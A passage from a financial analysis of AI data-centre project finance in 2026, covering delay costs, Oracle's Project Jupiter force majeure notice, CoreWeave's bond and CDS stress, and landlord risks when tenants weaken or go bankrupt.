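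If OpenAI's revenue fell well short of its plans, its shares would lose value and SoftBank would have to find cash for the August lenders. Investors would also doubt that OpenAI could pay its rent, so SB Energy would pay more to borrow or would need money from SoftBank. SoftBank's credit would then weaken, making its guarantee less valuable.

The guarantee could still survive the failure of OpenAI alone. At the end of June SoftBank's holdings were worth about $510 billion after deducting its margin loans, and its net debt was about $67 billion. OpenAI made up less than a fifth of the holdings, and Arm made up 60 per cent. But Arm's share price also depends on demand for AI, and it fell 23 per cent between the end of June and 5 August.

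SoftBank has borrowed heavily since then. By November its own shares had fallen by nearly half since June, and it had reported a quarterly loss of $7 billion (Wilkins, 2026, *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*). The August lenders are therefore well protected against trouble at OpenAI, but less so against a slump that hits both OpenAI and Arm.

A tenant's shares and debt can lose value at the same time. In one week of October, CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds passed 15 per cent, Parekh reports. A landlord's lender holding CoreWeave shares as extra security would have seen them lose value just as the rent became less certain.

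### Suppliers and investors that own part of their customers

Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and bought $2 billion of its shares in January 2026. OpenAI is an investor in SB Energy, its landlord, which Nvidia also backs. A plan announced in September 2025 for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips never closed. Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in early 2026 instead.

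Landlords also issue warrants, which are rights to buy shares, to win leases. SoftBank's energy business has granted them as incentives under its data-centre leases, presumably to the tenants, and SoftBank valued its obligation under them at about $6.5 billion at the end of June. TeraWulf gave its warrants to Google, the guarantor. A REIT has less freedom to take a tenant's shares in return, because it has to keep its stake below 10 per cent for the rent to count as qualifying REIT income.

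Such stakes give young companies money they might not be able to borrow. Shareholders also take losses before lenders do, so a supplier's investment makes its customer's debt safer. Owning shares also gives suppliers and tenants a reason to help the company. A chip maker with shares in a neocloud gains if the servers arrive on time and work, and a tenant with shares in its landlord loses money if it drives the landlord into default.

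The investment can also increase the supplier's sales. Under CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 loan, lenders advance about 71 per cent of the cost of servers, so $2 billion of new equity would be enough to buy $7 billion of them. If lenders advanced 90 per cent, it would be enough to buy $20 billion. Much of that spending would go back to Nvidia.

The case against these stakes is based on the same calculation. Lenders treat a neocloud's orders and growth as evidence of demand, but some of the growth depends on the supplier's willingness to keep investing. In a slump, Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shares in its customers would fall just as it had to keep its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. It would then have good reason to stop investing when those customers most needed the money.

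Investors who own part of a customer may also influence how others value it. SoftBank has a strong interest in a high valuation for OpenAI because a low one could force it to find cash. But it supplied only $30 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, so other investors accepted the price too. Some of them, including Nvidia and Amazon, also sell to OpenAI.

A stake bought with spare cash poses little risk to lenders, because the investor can lose the whole sum without having to sell anything. The risk is greater when the investor has borrowed against the stake, or when a lender counts a tenant's shares as separate protection against unpaid rent. A cautious lender would give those shares no value when deciding how much to lend against the lease.

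## What happens when the building is late?

A lender who assigns no value to the tenant's shares relies on the rent for repayment, and rent normally starts only when the tenant can use the building. If the building is late, the vehicle that owns it owes interest before it receives any rent, and may also owe the tenant compensation. The owner's equity absorbs these costs first.

### Six months late

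The hypothetical 100 MW data centre has $1,020 million of debt at 8 per cent, $180 million of equity and a lease worth $156 million a year. If it misses its planned opening date, the trouble usually builds in this order:

1. The account that pays interest during construction runs out at about the planned opening date, but interest continues at $6.8 million a month.
2. The expected rent of $13 million a month does not arrive.
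3. The vehicle pays interest from its reserve account, which only its owner can refill while there is no rent.
4. The landlord starts to owe the tenant late-delivery credits. A common formula is one day's free rent for each day of delay, sometimes rising to two days after the first few months.
5. The longstop date passes. After this date the tenant may end the lease if the building still isn't ready.

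A six-month delay costs about $41 million in interest and $78 million in credits. The total of $119 million is two-thirds of the owner's equity.

| Delay | Interest | Credits | Total | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $20 million | $39 million | $59 million | 33% |
| 6 months | $41 million | $78 million | $119 million | 66% |
| 9 months | $61 million | $117 million | $178 million | 99% |
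| 12 months | $82 million | $156 million | $238 million | 132% |

These figures assume that the lease runs for 15 years from the day the tenant moves in, so the rent arrives late but in full. If the lease instead ends on a fixed date, a six-month delay costs the landlord $156 million, half in rent it never recovers and half in credits.

The cash shortage also outlasts the delay. Tenants usually take their credits as free rent after they move in, so a building that opens six months late may earn nothing for a year after its planned opening. Abernathy's vehicle repays no principal until its campus is complete, but a similar term would not help the vehicle here during the free months, because its building would already be finished. That vehicle could owe lenders about $60 million in those six months, on top of the $41 million it paid during the delay.

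Free rent hurts bondholders more than a cash penalty would. A tenant claiming cash from the vehicle would normally rank behind the bondholders, who hold the collateral, but with free rent the money never reaches the lockbox.

After nine months, the delay has cost the owner as much as it originally invested. Whether the owner should keep paying depends on what the finished building would be worth. At a cap rate of 10 per cent, the owner's stake would be worth $540 million, so the owner should keep paying. At 13 per cent, the stake would be worth only $180 million, and the owner would do about as well to walk away. Because the debt is non-recourse, the lenders would then have to finish the building themselves or sell it unfinished.

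### Who pays for the delay?

Developers usually hire a builder for a fixed price or a guaranteed maximum price. If labour or materials cost more than expected, the builder bears the difference. But the price covers only the work in the contract, so if the developer changes the design or a utility connects the site late, the builder can normally claim more time and often more money.

A builder that is late through its own fault pays liquidated damages, a daily sum agreed in advance, up to a cap. In the example, each late day costs the owner about $650,000, made up of $224,000 in interest and $427,000 in credits. If the builder agreed to pay all of that, but capped its liability at 5 per cent of an $800 million contract, it would reach the $40 million cap after about two months.

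Insurance covers only some delays. A builder's risk policy pays to repair damage from events such as fires and storms. Developers can add cover for delay in start-up, which pays interest or lost income while the repairs hold up the opening. This added cover pays only after a waiting period, often a month or more, and only when insured damage caused the delay, so it does not cover the delay when a substation is simply delivered a year late.

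| Cause of delay | Who normally pays | What the owner still bears |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or faulty building work | The builder, up to a cap | Everything above the cap |
| Fire or storm damage | The insurer, after a waiting period | The waiting period and losses above the policy limit |
| Late transformers or generators that the developer ordered | The supplier, often only a small sum | Most of the cost |
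| Late grid connection, gas pipeline or permit | Usually nobody | Nearly everything, unless the tenant agreed to supply the power |
| The tenant's own design changes or late equipment | The tenant, whose rent often starts anyway | Little |

A force majeure clause in the lease can pause the landlord's late-delivery credits to the tenant and push back the longstop date after a storm or a strike. The landlord still owes its bondholders interest during the delay. Landlords and tenants bargain hard over whether a delay by the utility counts as force majeure.

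A parent's promise to finish the building may not cover the costs of delay. Abernathy's $100 million, for instance, is for completing construction if the money runs out, not for compensating a tenant. Lenders are best protected when a rich tenant agrees to pay from a fixed date, as Meta did at Hyperion.

The risk that the tenant leaves is harder to price. Fluidstack can reportedly leave a TeraWulf building that is more than 180 days late, but whether a tenant would use such a right depends on the market. When data centres are scarce, the tenant has nowhere else to go, and the landlord could probably let the building for more. In a slump, the tenant could leave or demand a lower rent. If the landlord in the example had to accept 20 per cent less rent, its coverage would fall from 1.31 to 1.05, or lower if it had borrowed to get through the delay.

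### Larger penalties and more delays

Tenants now demand over $5 million for each day a developer is late with power and facilities, up from about $1 million earlier in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Data Center Delay Penalties Hit $5M a Day* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. At that rate, a seven-month delay would cost a developer more than $1 billion.

The increase may partly reflect bigger projects. At the example's rent, a penalty of $5 million a day equals the daily rent for a campus of about 1,170 MW. At the higher rent that Anthropic will pay in Kentucky, it equals the daily rent for about 760 MW. For a gigawatt campus, the penalty is therefore close to the old formula of a day's rent for a day's delay. For the 100 MW example, it would be nearly 12 times the daily rent, and six months of it would exceed five times the owner's equity. 24/7 Wall St. warns that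 a delay of one quarter can now cost as much as a year's rent, but at the example's rent that is true only for sites of about 290 MW or less. These penalties are also what tenants have demanded, and developers may have negotiated some of them down.

At least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, according to the regulatory data firm RegLayer, which considers its count conservative. Parekh takes this figure from the *Financial Times*, along with Bernstein's estimate that only about 35 per cent of the planned US pipeline is credible. Neither figure measures how often a financed building is late, because RegLayer counts late and abandoned projects together, and many projects in Bernstein's pipeline have probably never had a tenant or a loan.

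The cause of a delay matters to lenders because builders and insurers rarely pay for delays caused by local opposition or a refused power connection. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, and some utility regulators refuse to connect projects that don't bring their own power.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle, the tenant at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, took responsibility for securing power. It has leased the 1,400-acre campus in Doña Ana County to supply computing to OpenAI. The campus is part of Stargate, a data-centre programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and its developer is Stack Infrastructure, which Blue Owl owns. The county is issuing industrial revenue bonds for the project. The county holds title to the campus and the project rents it (S&P Global, 2026), an arrangement American counties commonly use to reduce a project's property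 tax.

Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reports that about 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion. The four lead banks, including Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas, planned to sell the debt to other investors. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, so debt makes up about 86 per cent of the combined $21 billion.

The New Mexico campus has a planned capacity of 2.45 GW (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Bloom Energy fuel cells are to generate its electricity from natural gas, which requires a new pipeline. The state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, twice refused to let the pipeline company Energy Transfer cross state trust land, citing environmental concerns and minimal revenue (D’Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline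 again*). By August the pipeline had been delayed to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that the New Mexico build was "definitely on track". Eight days later, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the project's loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Healthy loans trade close to face value, but those prices valued the $18 billion of loans at $16.0–16.4 billion. *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, by 高, reports that the banks' attempt to sell to a wider group of investors had stalled, leaving them with more of the debt than they had planned.

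On 24 September news emerged that Oracle had sent Blue Owl's unit a force majeure notice, citing possible delays in securing power. Oracle's shares fell by about 4 per cent. Oracle wanted to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 opening, not to leave the project. In KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, Oracle says that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule" and that it is "reimagining" the power plan. Blue Owl said the notice did not change financial commitments to the project.

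Tenants rarely invoke force majeure over power, since the landlord normally has to deliver it. A person familiar with the contract told Reuters that Oracle was responsible for securing power and for the debt costs, and could not terminate the lease under any circumstances. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), the same person said that Oracle pays a lower rent during development, which gives Blue Owl a 9 per cent yield on its equity, and that the yield should rise to about 11 per cent after completion. The person said the notice extends the period of lower rent and delays the higher rent, which Blue Owl still receives for its full planned duration.

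On these figures, the notice saves Oracle little. Two percentage points on $3 billion is $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. If the loans cost 6.4 per cent, the reported rate on Vantage's loan for other Oracle sites, Oracle would still have to cover about $96 million a month in interest. The saving could be larger if the full rent also includes principal repayments that do not start until the campus is complete.

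Oracle may have an absolute duty to pay rent even though the date on which the full rent begins can still move. This would explain how it could send the notice under a lease that supposedly allows no excuse for not paying. Mark (2026), in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Oracle must pay rent whether or not the site has power, and calls the notice an aggressive attempt to pause or defer that rent. Bloomberg thought it uncertain whether the notice would free Oracle from any financial obligation.

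Oracle therefore bears most of the cost of delay that would fall on the landlord in the 100 MW example. It would be paying for a campus that could not yet earn revenue from OpenAI. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said Oracle had the "most tenuous of cash positions" among the major hyperscalers. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in its latest quarter, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier.

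This arrangement exposes the banks to Oracle's credit risk instead of construction risk, and S&P had cut Oracle's rating in July to one step above junk. The loans' price fell before news of the notice, so the fall probably had more to do with Oracle's credit and the banks' wish to sell than with the pipeline. A long delay would still weaken Oracle's credit, however, by using up its cash.

Work on the Project Jupiter campus continued in the autumn, but its power supply made little progress. Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Construction of the power plant had still not begun on 19 October because the developers were waiting for an air-quality permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

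In November the Dutch bank ING reportedly offered 12 data-centre loans worth about $500 million for sale, including a $25 million piece of the Jupiter debt. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) gives a deadline of 19 November for bids. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, calls the sale the first open price test for Stargate-linked debt. The test would be small, since ING is offering only about 0.14 per cent of the Jupiter loan. Buyers submit sealed bids, so the public might not learn the prices. Banks also sell sound loans to reduce their exposure to an industry or free up capital, and nobody involved has said that any of these loans is impaired.

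### Nscale's missing power

Nscale, a British neocloud, has lost Microsoft as the planned anchor tenant of its first UK data centre, in Loughton, Essex, because the site could not get electricity soon enough. The grid may not supply the power until the 2030s. The *Telegraph* reported on 18 October that Microsoft had pulled out, according to Parekh. Nscale said its relationship with Microsoft was unchanged and it was considering other sites and sources of power.

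No ordinary reserve account could cover a wait that long. If the 100 MW example were ready in 2027 but had no power until 2030, three years' interest would come to about $245 million, well over the owner's entire equity. A developer in that position has to find another source of electricity or sell the site, and is much better off if it has not yet borrowed the construction money.

Nscale has more at stake in West Virginia, where a delay to a major project would let Anthropic walk away from a $45 billion deal. In August Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running, of the nearly 500,000 it plans. Until the West Virginia site opens, lenders cannot treat the $45 billion as firm income, however good Anthropic's credit is.

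Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 per cent of Nscale's contracts, according to the filing for its planned stock-market listing. Separate vehicles can stop a problem at one site from becoming a legal claim on another, but they don't make up for the loss of such a large customer. If Anthropic left, Nscale would lose much of the future income that shareholders count on when they fund its other sites.

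### CoreWeave's late sites in 2025

When a landlord delivers a building late, CoreWeave may not owe rent yet, but it cannot bill its customer either. Any servers it has already bought lose value while there is no hall to put them in.

In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion and blamed delays by an outside developer. It also cut its capital spending forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, since it could not install equipment in unfinished buildings. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that rain and wind had delayed concrete work at a site in Denton, Texas, by about two months. The site, intended for OpenAI, belonged to Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that CoreWeave had tried to buy that year.

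CoreWeave said that the affected customer had agreed to a later delivery schedule that preserved the full value of the contract, so the two-month delay only postponed the revenue. The customer had little reason to cancel, because it would have had to wait for another site.

The loan covenants were still based on the old schedule, so a late building could have put CoreWeave in breach even though its customer still wanted the service.

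At the end of December 2025, CoreWeave and its lenders amended DDTL 3.0, a $2.6 billion GPU-backed loan. They lowered the cash CoreWeave had to hold, postponed the first tests of whether its income covered its debt payments, and gave it more freedom to cover a shortfall with its own money. The lenders had good reason to agree, because declaring a default would have left them with servers but no working data centre and put at risk a contract that the customer was still willing to honour.

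## What happens when the tenant's credit weakens?

The lenders who relaxed CoreWeave's covenants in 2025 could be patient because the customer behind the delayed contract could still pay. CoreWeave's landlords are more exposed because they depend on CoreWeave itself for 12 to 15 years of rent. In October 2026, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied that the company would probably default within five years.

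### The sell-off of October 2026

Investors had been eager to lend to CoreWeave in the spring. The Information reports that in April 2026 the company offered $1.25 billion of junk bonds and $3 billion of convertible securities (debt that holders can exchange for shares), then raised the total by $1 billion. A week later it sold another $1 billion of bonds without holding investor meetings. In June it sold more bonds due in 2032 at a yield of 9.675 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

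These bonds are unsecured debts of the parent company. Their holders have no claim on particular servers or customer contracts, and rely on whatever cash reaches the parent after its equipment vehicles have paid their own lenders.

MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reports that the April bonds had fallen to 81 cents on the dollar by Wednesday 14 October, a yield of more than 15 per cent. CoreWeave's shares fell by 15.5 per cent that day. On Thursday the April bonds' yield briefly passed 16 per cent, and the June bonds yielded about 15 per cent at just under 80 cents, the price below which traders conventionally call a bond distressed. A buyer who paid 80 cents for a June bond would collect about 9.6 cents of interest a year and get a full dollar back in 2032, if CoreWeave survived to pay it.

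No single event explains the fall. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, point to a high inflation figure that morning, which briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3 per cent. 赵, relaying the *Financial Times*, lists signs of weaker demand: OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing and disclosed lower annualised revenue than investors expected, and Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed. Both kinds of news hurt a company like CoreWeave, which BCA Research analysts quoted in KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses* called "a highly indebted play on future data center demand".

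Higher interest rates cannot be the whole explanation, because other risky borrowers paid much less to borrow. On 13 October the average American junk bond yielded 3.16 percentage points more than government bonds, while CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 10 points more. S&P rated CoreWeave in the B category, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that its bonds were "trading more like triple-C", the category below.

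CoreWeave said it was confident in its backlog, "which more than supports all of our debt obligations". Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 15 October that CoreWeave did not need Nvidia's money and that its cost of capital was falling. CoreWeave's next loan carried a higher spread than the one in March, which does not support Huang's claim about the cost of capital.

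CoreWeave owed the same amount on its existing bonds after their price fell, but the fall mattered because the company needed more money. 董 reports that Brad Zelnick, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, expected CoreWeave to generate about $10 billion from operations over the next twelve months and to need about $45 billion for capital spending. If it had raised half of the $35 billion gap by selling bonds at 16 per cent, it would have owed another $2.8 billion of interest a year, more than its revenue for the second quarter.

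Zelnick still recommended buying the shares. CoreWeave had $15.5 billion of available liquidity at the end of June, investment-grade customers accounted for 60–65 per cent of its backlog, and the expected return on new contracts had risen from about 15 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Those returns exceed the cost of secured loans but would not leave much after paying 16 per cent on bonds.

### What a CDS price implies

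The buyer of a credit default swap (CDS) pays the seller a fee each quarter. If the borrower defaults, the seller gives the buyer the bonds' full face value (*Oracle and CoreWeave Credit Default Swap Spreads Widening*, 2025). The price of five-year swaps on CoreWeave reached 1,117 basis points in mid-October, so insuring $10 million of its bonds cost about $1.1 million a year.

If the seller charges only enough to cover its expected losses, the yearly fee, *s*, equals the yearly rate of default, *h*, multiplied by the share of the money that lenders lose in a default. If lenders recover a share *R*, they lose 1 − *R*, so *h* = *s* ÷ (1 − *R*). Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40 per cent. For CoreWeave, *h* is therefore 0.1117 ÷ 0.6, or about 19 per cent a year.

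The chance of default within *T* years is 1 − exp(−*s* × *T* ÷ (1 − *R*)). Over five years it is 1 − exp(−0.93), or about 61 per cent. According to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), Reuters put the odds at nearly 63 per cent, which matches the price of about 1,200 basis points it reported the same week. The table applies the formula to other dates. The prices come from several data providers, so small differences in price mean little.

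| Date in 2026 | Five-year CDS price | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 basis points | 37% |
| 12 October | 881 basis points | 52% |
| Mid-October | 1,117 basis points | 61% |
| 25 November | 1,314 basis points | 67% |

The result depends heavily on how much lenders are assumed to recover. The October price implies a 50 per cent chance of default if they would recover 20 per cent, and 43 per cent if they would recover nothing. The 40 per cent assumption may be too high for CoreWeave's unsecured lenders, since other lenders have the first claim on so many of its servers and contracts. If so, default is less likely than the headline figure suggests, but would cost bondholders more.

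Market-implied odds also usually overstate the real ones, because sellers of default insurance charge more than their expected losses. They charge even more when a default would probably come in a slump that hurt their other investments, as CoreWeave's would. Some traders also buy swaps on a few indebted companies to bet against the whole AI boom, rather than because they are worried about those companies. DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reports that investors were buying protection on CoreWeave and Oracle that week. Their demand raises the price without making either company more likely to default.

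The overstatement is normally smaller for weak companies than for strong ones. In 2005 John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White compared the default rates implied by bond prices with historical ones. The implied rate was about ten times the historical rate for A-rated companies but only about 1.2 times for B-rated ones. Dividing CoreWeave's implied rate by 1.2 would still leave a 54 per cent chance of default within five years. Historically, about a fifth of B-rated companies have defaulted in that time. CoreWeave's actual chance of default probably lies between the two, which is a serious risk for a landlord with a 15-year lease.

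董 compares CoreWeave's CDS price with Lehman Brothers' in the days before Lehman failed in 2008. This makes CoreWeave look closer to collapse than it was. Lehman had to renew much of its borrowing every day, while CoreWeave's loans and bonds run for years, so a loss of confidence would hurt CoreWeave much more slowly.

### November and December

On 10 November, CoreWeave reported quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168 per cent in a year, and a backlog of $132.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). But its interest expense was $846 million, four times its operating income of $207 million. Its debt grew from $35.6 billion at the end of June to about $46.9 billion at the end of September.

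CoreWeave's executives said the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 if yields stayed where they were. CoreWeave would rely instead on loans secured on particular contracts, supplier credit, its own cash flow, and about $9 billion that customers were due to prepay over the next three months.

This plan avoids borrowing at 16 per cent, but it leaves less for the parent's existing bondholders. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, reviewed seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that the cash from each deal repays that deal's loan first. The parent has to pay the interest on its bonds, its suppliers and its own share of the cost of new equipment. At the third quarter's pace, 43–62 per cent of the principal due in 2027 falls outside the seven loans.

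Advance payments also bring forward income that CoreWeave would otherwise receive later. If it spends the money on servers, the customer pays less in the years when rent on the building is still due, and CoreWeave has to cover that rent from other contracts.

Bond investors remained worried, and the CDS price reached a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. A week later, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion against its Meta contract at a rate 0.25 percentage points lower than its banks had first proposed, 金融界 reports. The two prices are consistent because the lenders were mainly judging Meta's credit and CoreWeave's ability to run servers, while bondholders were judging whether enough cash would reach the parent company.

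### The landlords behind CoreWeave

Landlords are somewhere between the secured lenders and the bondholders. A landlord that leases to one of CoreWeave's equipment vehicles is paid before the vehicle repays its GPU lenders, so it could keep receiving rent even if CoreWeave defaulted on its bonds. The landlord loses this protection if CoreWeave has no customer for the building or no working servers in it.

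Seven bonds on Morgan Stanley's list depend on CoreWeave's rent. They finance 1,512 MW, more than the bonds that depend on any other tenant, and total $14.1 billion, which 董 breaks down.

| Borrower or site | Bonds | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital (two bonds) | $3.94 billion | Ellendale, North Dakota |
| Galaxy Digital | $3.51 billion | A campus in Texas |
| Core Scientific | $3.3 billion | 590 MW in Texas, Georgia, Oklahoma and North Carolina |
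| Edged | $1.3 billion | Let to CoreWeave and Alibaba |
| Blue Owl's affiliate | $1.12 billion | 76 MW near Richmond, Virginia |
| Elk Grove Village | $0.9 billion | A site in Illinois |

The rent on these buildings and the fixed interest on the bonds did not change in October. A tenant's weaker credit affects the landlord when it next has to borrow. On $1 billion of debt, the difference between Applied Digital's rate in June and the Richmond developer's in September is $22.5 million a year in interest.

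Applied Digital must refinance its two bonds when they mature in 2030 and 2031. By then, many of CoreWeave's current customer contracts, which run for four to six years, will be close to ending. The high credit ratings of Meta and Microsoft therefore support the first few years of rent much better than the last ten.

A bond's spread depended heavily on how close its building was to completion. On 28 September, two weeks before the sell-off, Applied Digital's 9.25 per cent bond traded at 104.75 cents on the dollar, a spread of 218 basis points over the benchmark. Its last building was due for delivery on 31 October. Galaxy's bond, for a campus that will not be complete until March 2028, had a spread of 559 basis points. CoreWeave is the tenant in both cases.

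The risk of delay can even matter more than the tenant's credit. The widest spread in Morgan Stanley's list, 599 basis points, was on a bond for an Oklahoma project leased to the trading firm Jane Street and due for completion in October 2028.

A nearly finished building is less risky for lenders than one at an earlier stage. The owner has spent most of the construction money, rent is about to start, and if the tenant fails, lenders have something they can let to someone else. If the tenant fails earlier in construction, lenders might have to find more money before they could let the building. Local opposition to new sites has also made data centres that are already running more valuable, according to Tom Murphy, a bond manager at Columbia Threadneedle.

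Bonds that depend on much stronger tenants also fell. By mid-October, 赵 reports, Hyperion's bonds had dropped from above face value in early July to about 92 cents on the dollar, and those for QTS's campus in Georgia, where Microsoft is the tenant, traded below 88 cents. Some of the fall has nothing to do with tenants. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, and a rise in market yields of a little under one percentage point cuts the price of a bond that long by about 8 per cent.

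### Oracle

Oracle is larger than CoreWeave and has a better credit rating, but since S&P's cut in July that rating has been only one step above junk. Five-year credit default swaps on Oracle's debt cost 80 basis points in November 2025, already the highest in about two years, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). They set a record in July 2026, when traders were asking whether cheap Chinese models would make computing capacity less profitable, as Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) explains. During the October sell-off they rose 36 basis points in two days, to 288.

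Under the CDS formula, a spread of 80 basis points implies a 6 per cent chance of default within five years, and 288 implies 21 per cent. The real odds are probably well below that, as implied default rates tend to be much higher than actual ones for investment-grade companies. Traders were also buying Oracle's swaps as a hedge. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the swaps were already their favourite way to hedge against an AI crash.

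A cut to junk would be expensive for Oracle even without a default, because investors that may hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell. Deutsche Bank's analysts warned that worry about Oracle could become self-fulfilling, as falling bond prices raise the cost of the borrowing that investors are worried about. The selling might be gradual, since many funds may keep a downgraded bond for a while. The main Bloomberg index of investment-grade bonds also uses the middle rating of the three big agencies, so a cut by S&P alone would not necessarily remove Oracle from it.

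If Oracle were downgraded, it would still have to pay its rent, but the ratings of bonds that depend on that rent would probably fall. These include the $14 billion issue for the Michigan campus, which KBRA rates BBB and whose price had already fallen to 87 cents on the dollar. Any fund that must sell Oracle's own bonds would then have to sell the landlords' bonds too. Two other bonds that depend on Oracle's rent, for an Applied Digital site and for the developer Yondr's site in Loudoun County, already paid 1.85–2.2 percentage points more than Oracle's debt of the same maturity.

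The cost would fall mainly on developers who had signed a lease with Oracle but not yet borrowed, or who had to refinance soon. Those with long fixed-rate bonds would be little affected until the bonds matured.

### When the tenant goes bankrupt

If a tenant files for reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the landlord cannot evict it or end the lease simply because it filed. The tenant must keep paying rent that falls due after the filing, and normally has 120 days, which the court can extend by 90, to choose between two courses:

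1. It can keep the lease (lawyers say "assume"). It must then pay any overdue rent and show that it can meet its future obligations. It can also transfer the lease to another company, usually even if the lease forbids that.
2. It can reject the lease. The landlord gets its building back, along with a claim for damages that ranks alongside the tenant's other unsecured debts.

A bankrupt tenant keeps the leases that are worth having. If it pays $156 million a year for a building that would now let for $240 million, it can sell the lease to another company, and its creditors share the profit. If the building would let for only $100 million, the tenant rejects the lease. The landlord therefore tends to get its building back when market rents are low.

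Section 502(b)(6) of the Code then limits the landlord's claim for future rent to 15 per cent of the remaining term, with a minimum of one year's rent and a maximum of three. The landlord can also claim unpaid rent from before the filing. Congress wanted to stop landlords with very long leases from taking most of what a bankrupt company had left for its creditors.

Suppose the tenant of the hypothetical 100 MW data centre rejects its lease with 12 years and $1,872 million of rent remaining. The landlord can claim rent for 15 per cent of the remaining term, or 1.8 years, which comes to about $281 million. The landlord's vehicle has made three yearly payments on its debt and still owes $898 million.

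Even the $281 million is only an unsecured claim. If unsecured creditors receive 40 cents on the dollar, the vehicle collects about $112 million, perhaps years later, and at 20 cents it collects $56 million. The other $786–842 million has to come from the building.

The limit applies to leases of property. CoreWeave occupies some of its data centres under licences, and a landlord might argue that the limit does not apply to a contract for power, cooling and space in a shared hall because it is a contract for a service. Courts look at what a contract does, not at its title, so neither side could be sure of the result.

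### Finding another tenant

The landlord's losses depend mostly on how quickly it can relet the building and at what rent. The table continues the example with invented costs. While the building is empty, unpaid interest at 8 per cent adds to the $898 million debt, and the landlord spends $25 million a year on taxes, insurance and upkeep that the old tenant paid. Adapting the building for a new tenant costs another $25 million. The vehicle recovers $112 million from the bankruptcy, and its lenders agree to a new 15-year repayment schedule at the same interest rate.

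| Time empty | Debt after costs and recovery | Yearly payment | New rent needed, as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $860 million | $100 million | 64% |
| 1 year | $907 million | $106 million | 68% |
| 2 years | $1,010 million | $118 million | 76% |

Lenders could be repaid in full even if the new rent were a quarter to a third lower than the old one, provided they were willing to wait, which they may not be. The bonds could mature in the meantime, and new lenders who had just seen a tenant fail would probably want more than 8 per cent interest. At 10 per cent, the building that stood empty for a year would need 76 per cent of its old rent to repay its debt in full.

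Bond terms can allow less time than the table shows. For example, Ellendale's bonds give the vehicle six to twelve months to replace a lost lease.

In late 2026, reletting would probably be easy. Anthropic's rent per megawatt in Kentucky is one and a half times the rent in the example, and few data centres in the main American markets are vacant. A landlord that lost CoreWeave in such a market might well find a better tenant. However, CoreWeave would be unlikely to give up its lease, because it could sell it instead.

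Why a tenant fails therefore matters more to its landlord than how likely it is to fail. The fear in October was mainly that CoreWeave could not afford to borrow, which could bankrupt it while customers were still queuing for its computers. Someone would then buy the business or its leases and keep paying rent. If demand collapsed, CoreWeave and other neoclouds would reject their more expensive leases, and their landlords would all be looking for new tenants at the same time.

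The consultancy Gartner predicted in October that 80 per cent of neoclouds would stop operating independently before 2030. That would include neoclouds bought by hyperscalers, in which case the landlord may gain a richer tenant.

A building would be harder to relet if its cooling was designed for one customer's servers or its power contract was in the tenant's name. The servers the old tenant used may also still be in the halls, and may belong to a special-purpose vehicle whose lenders have the first claim on them. Those lenders could be the landlord's best prospect for a new lease, since they would want to keep the servers running.

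### Guarantors and cross-default

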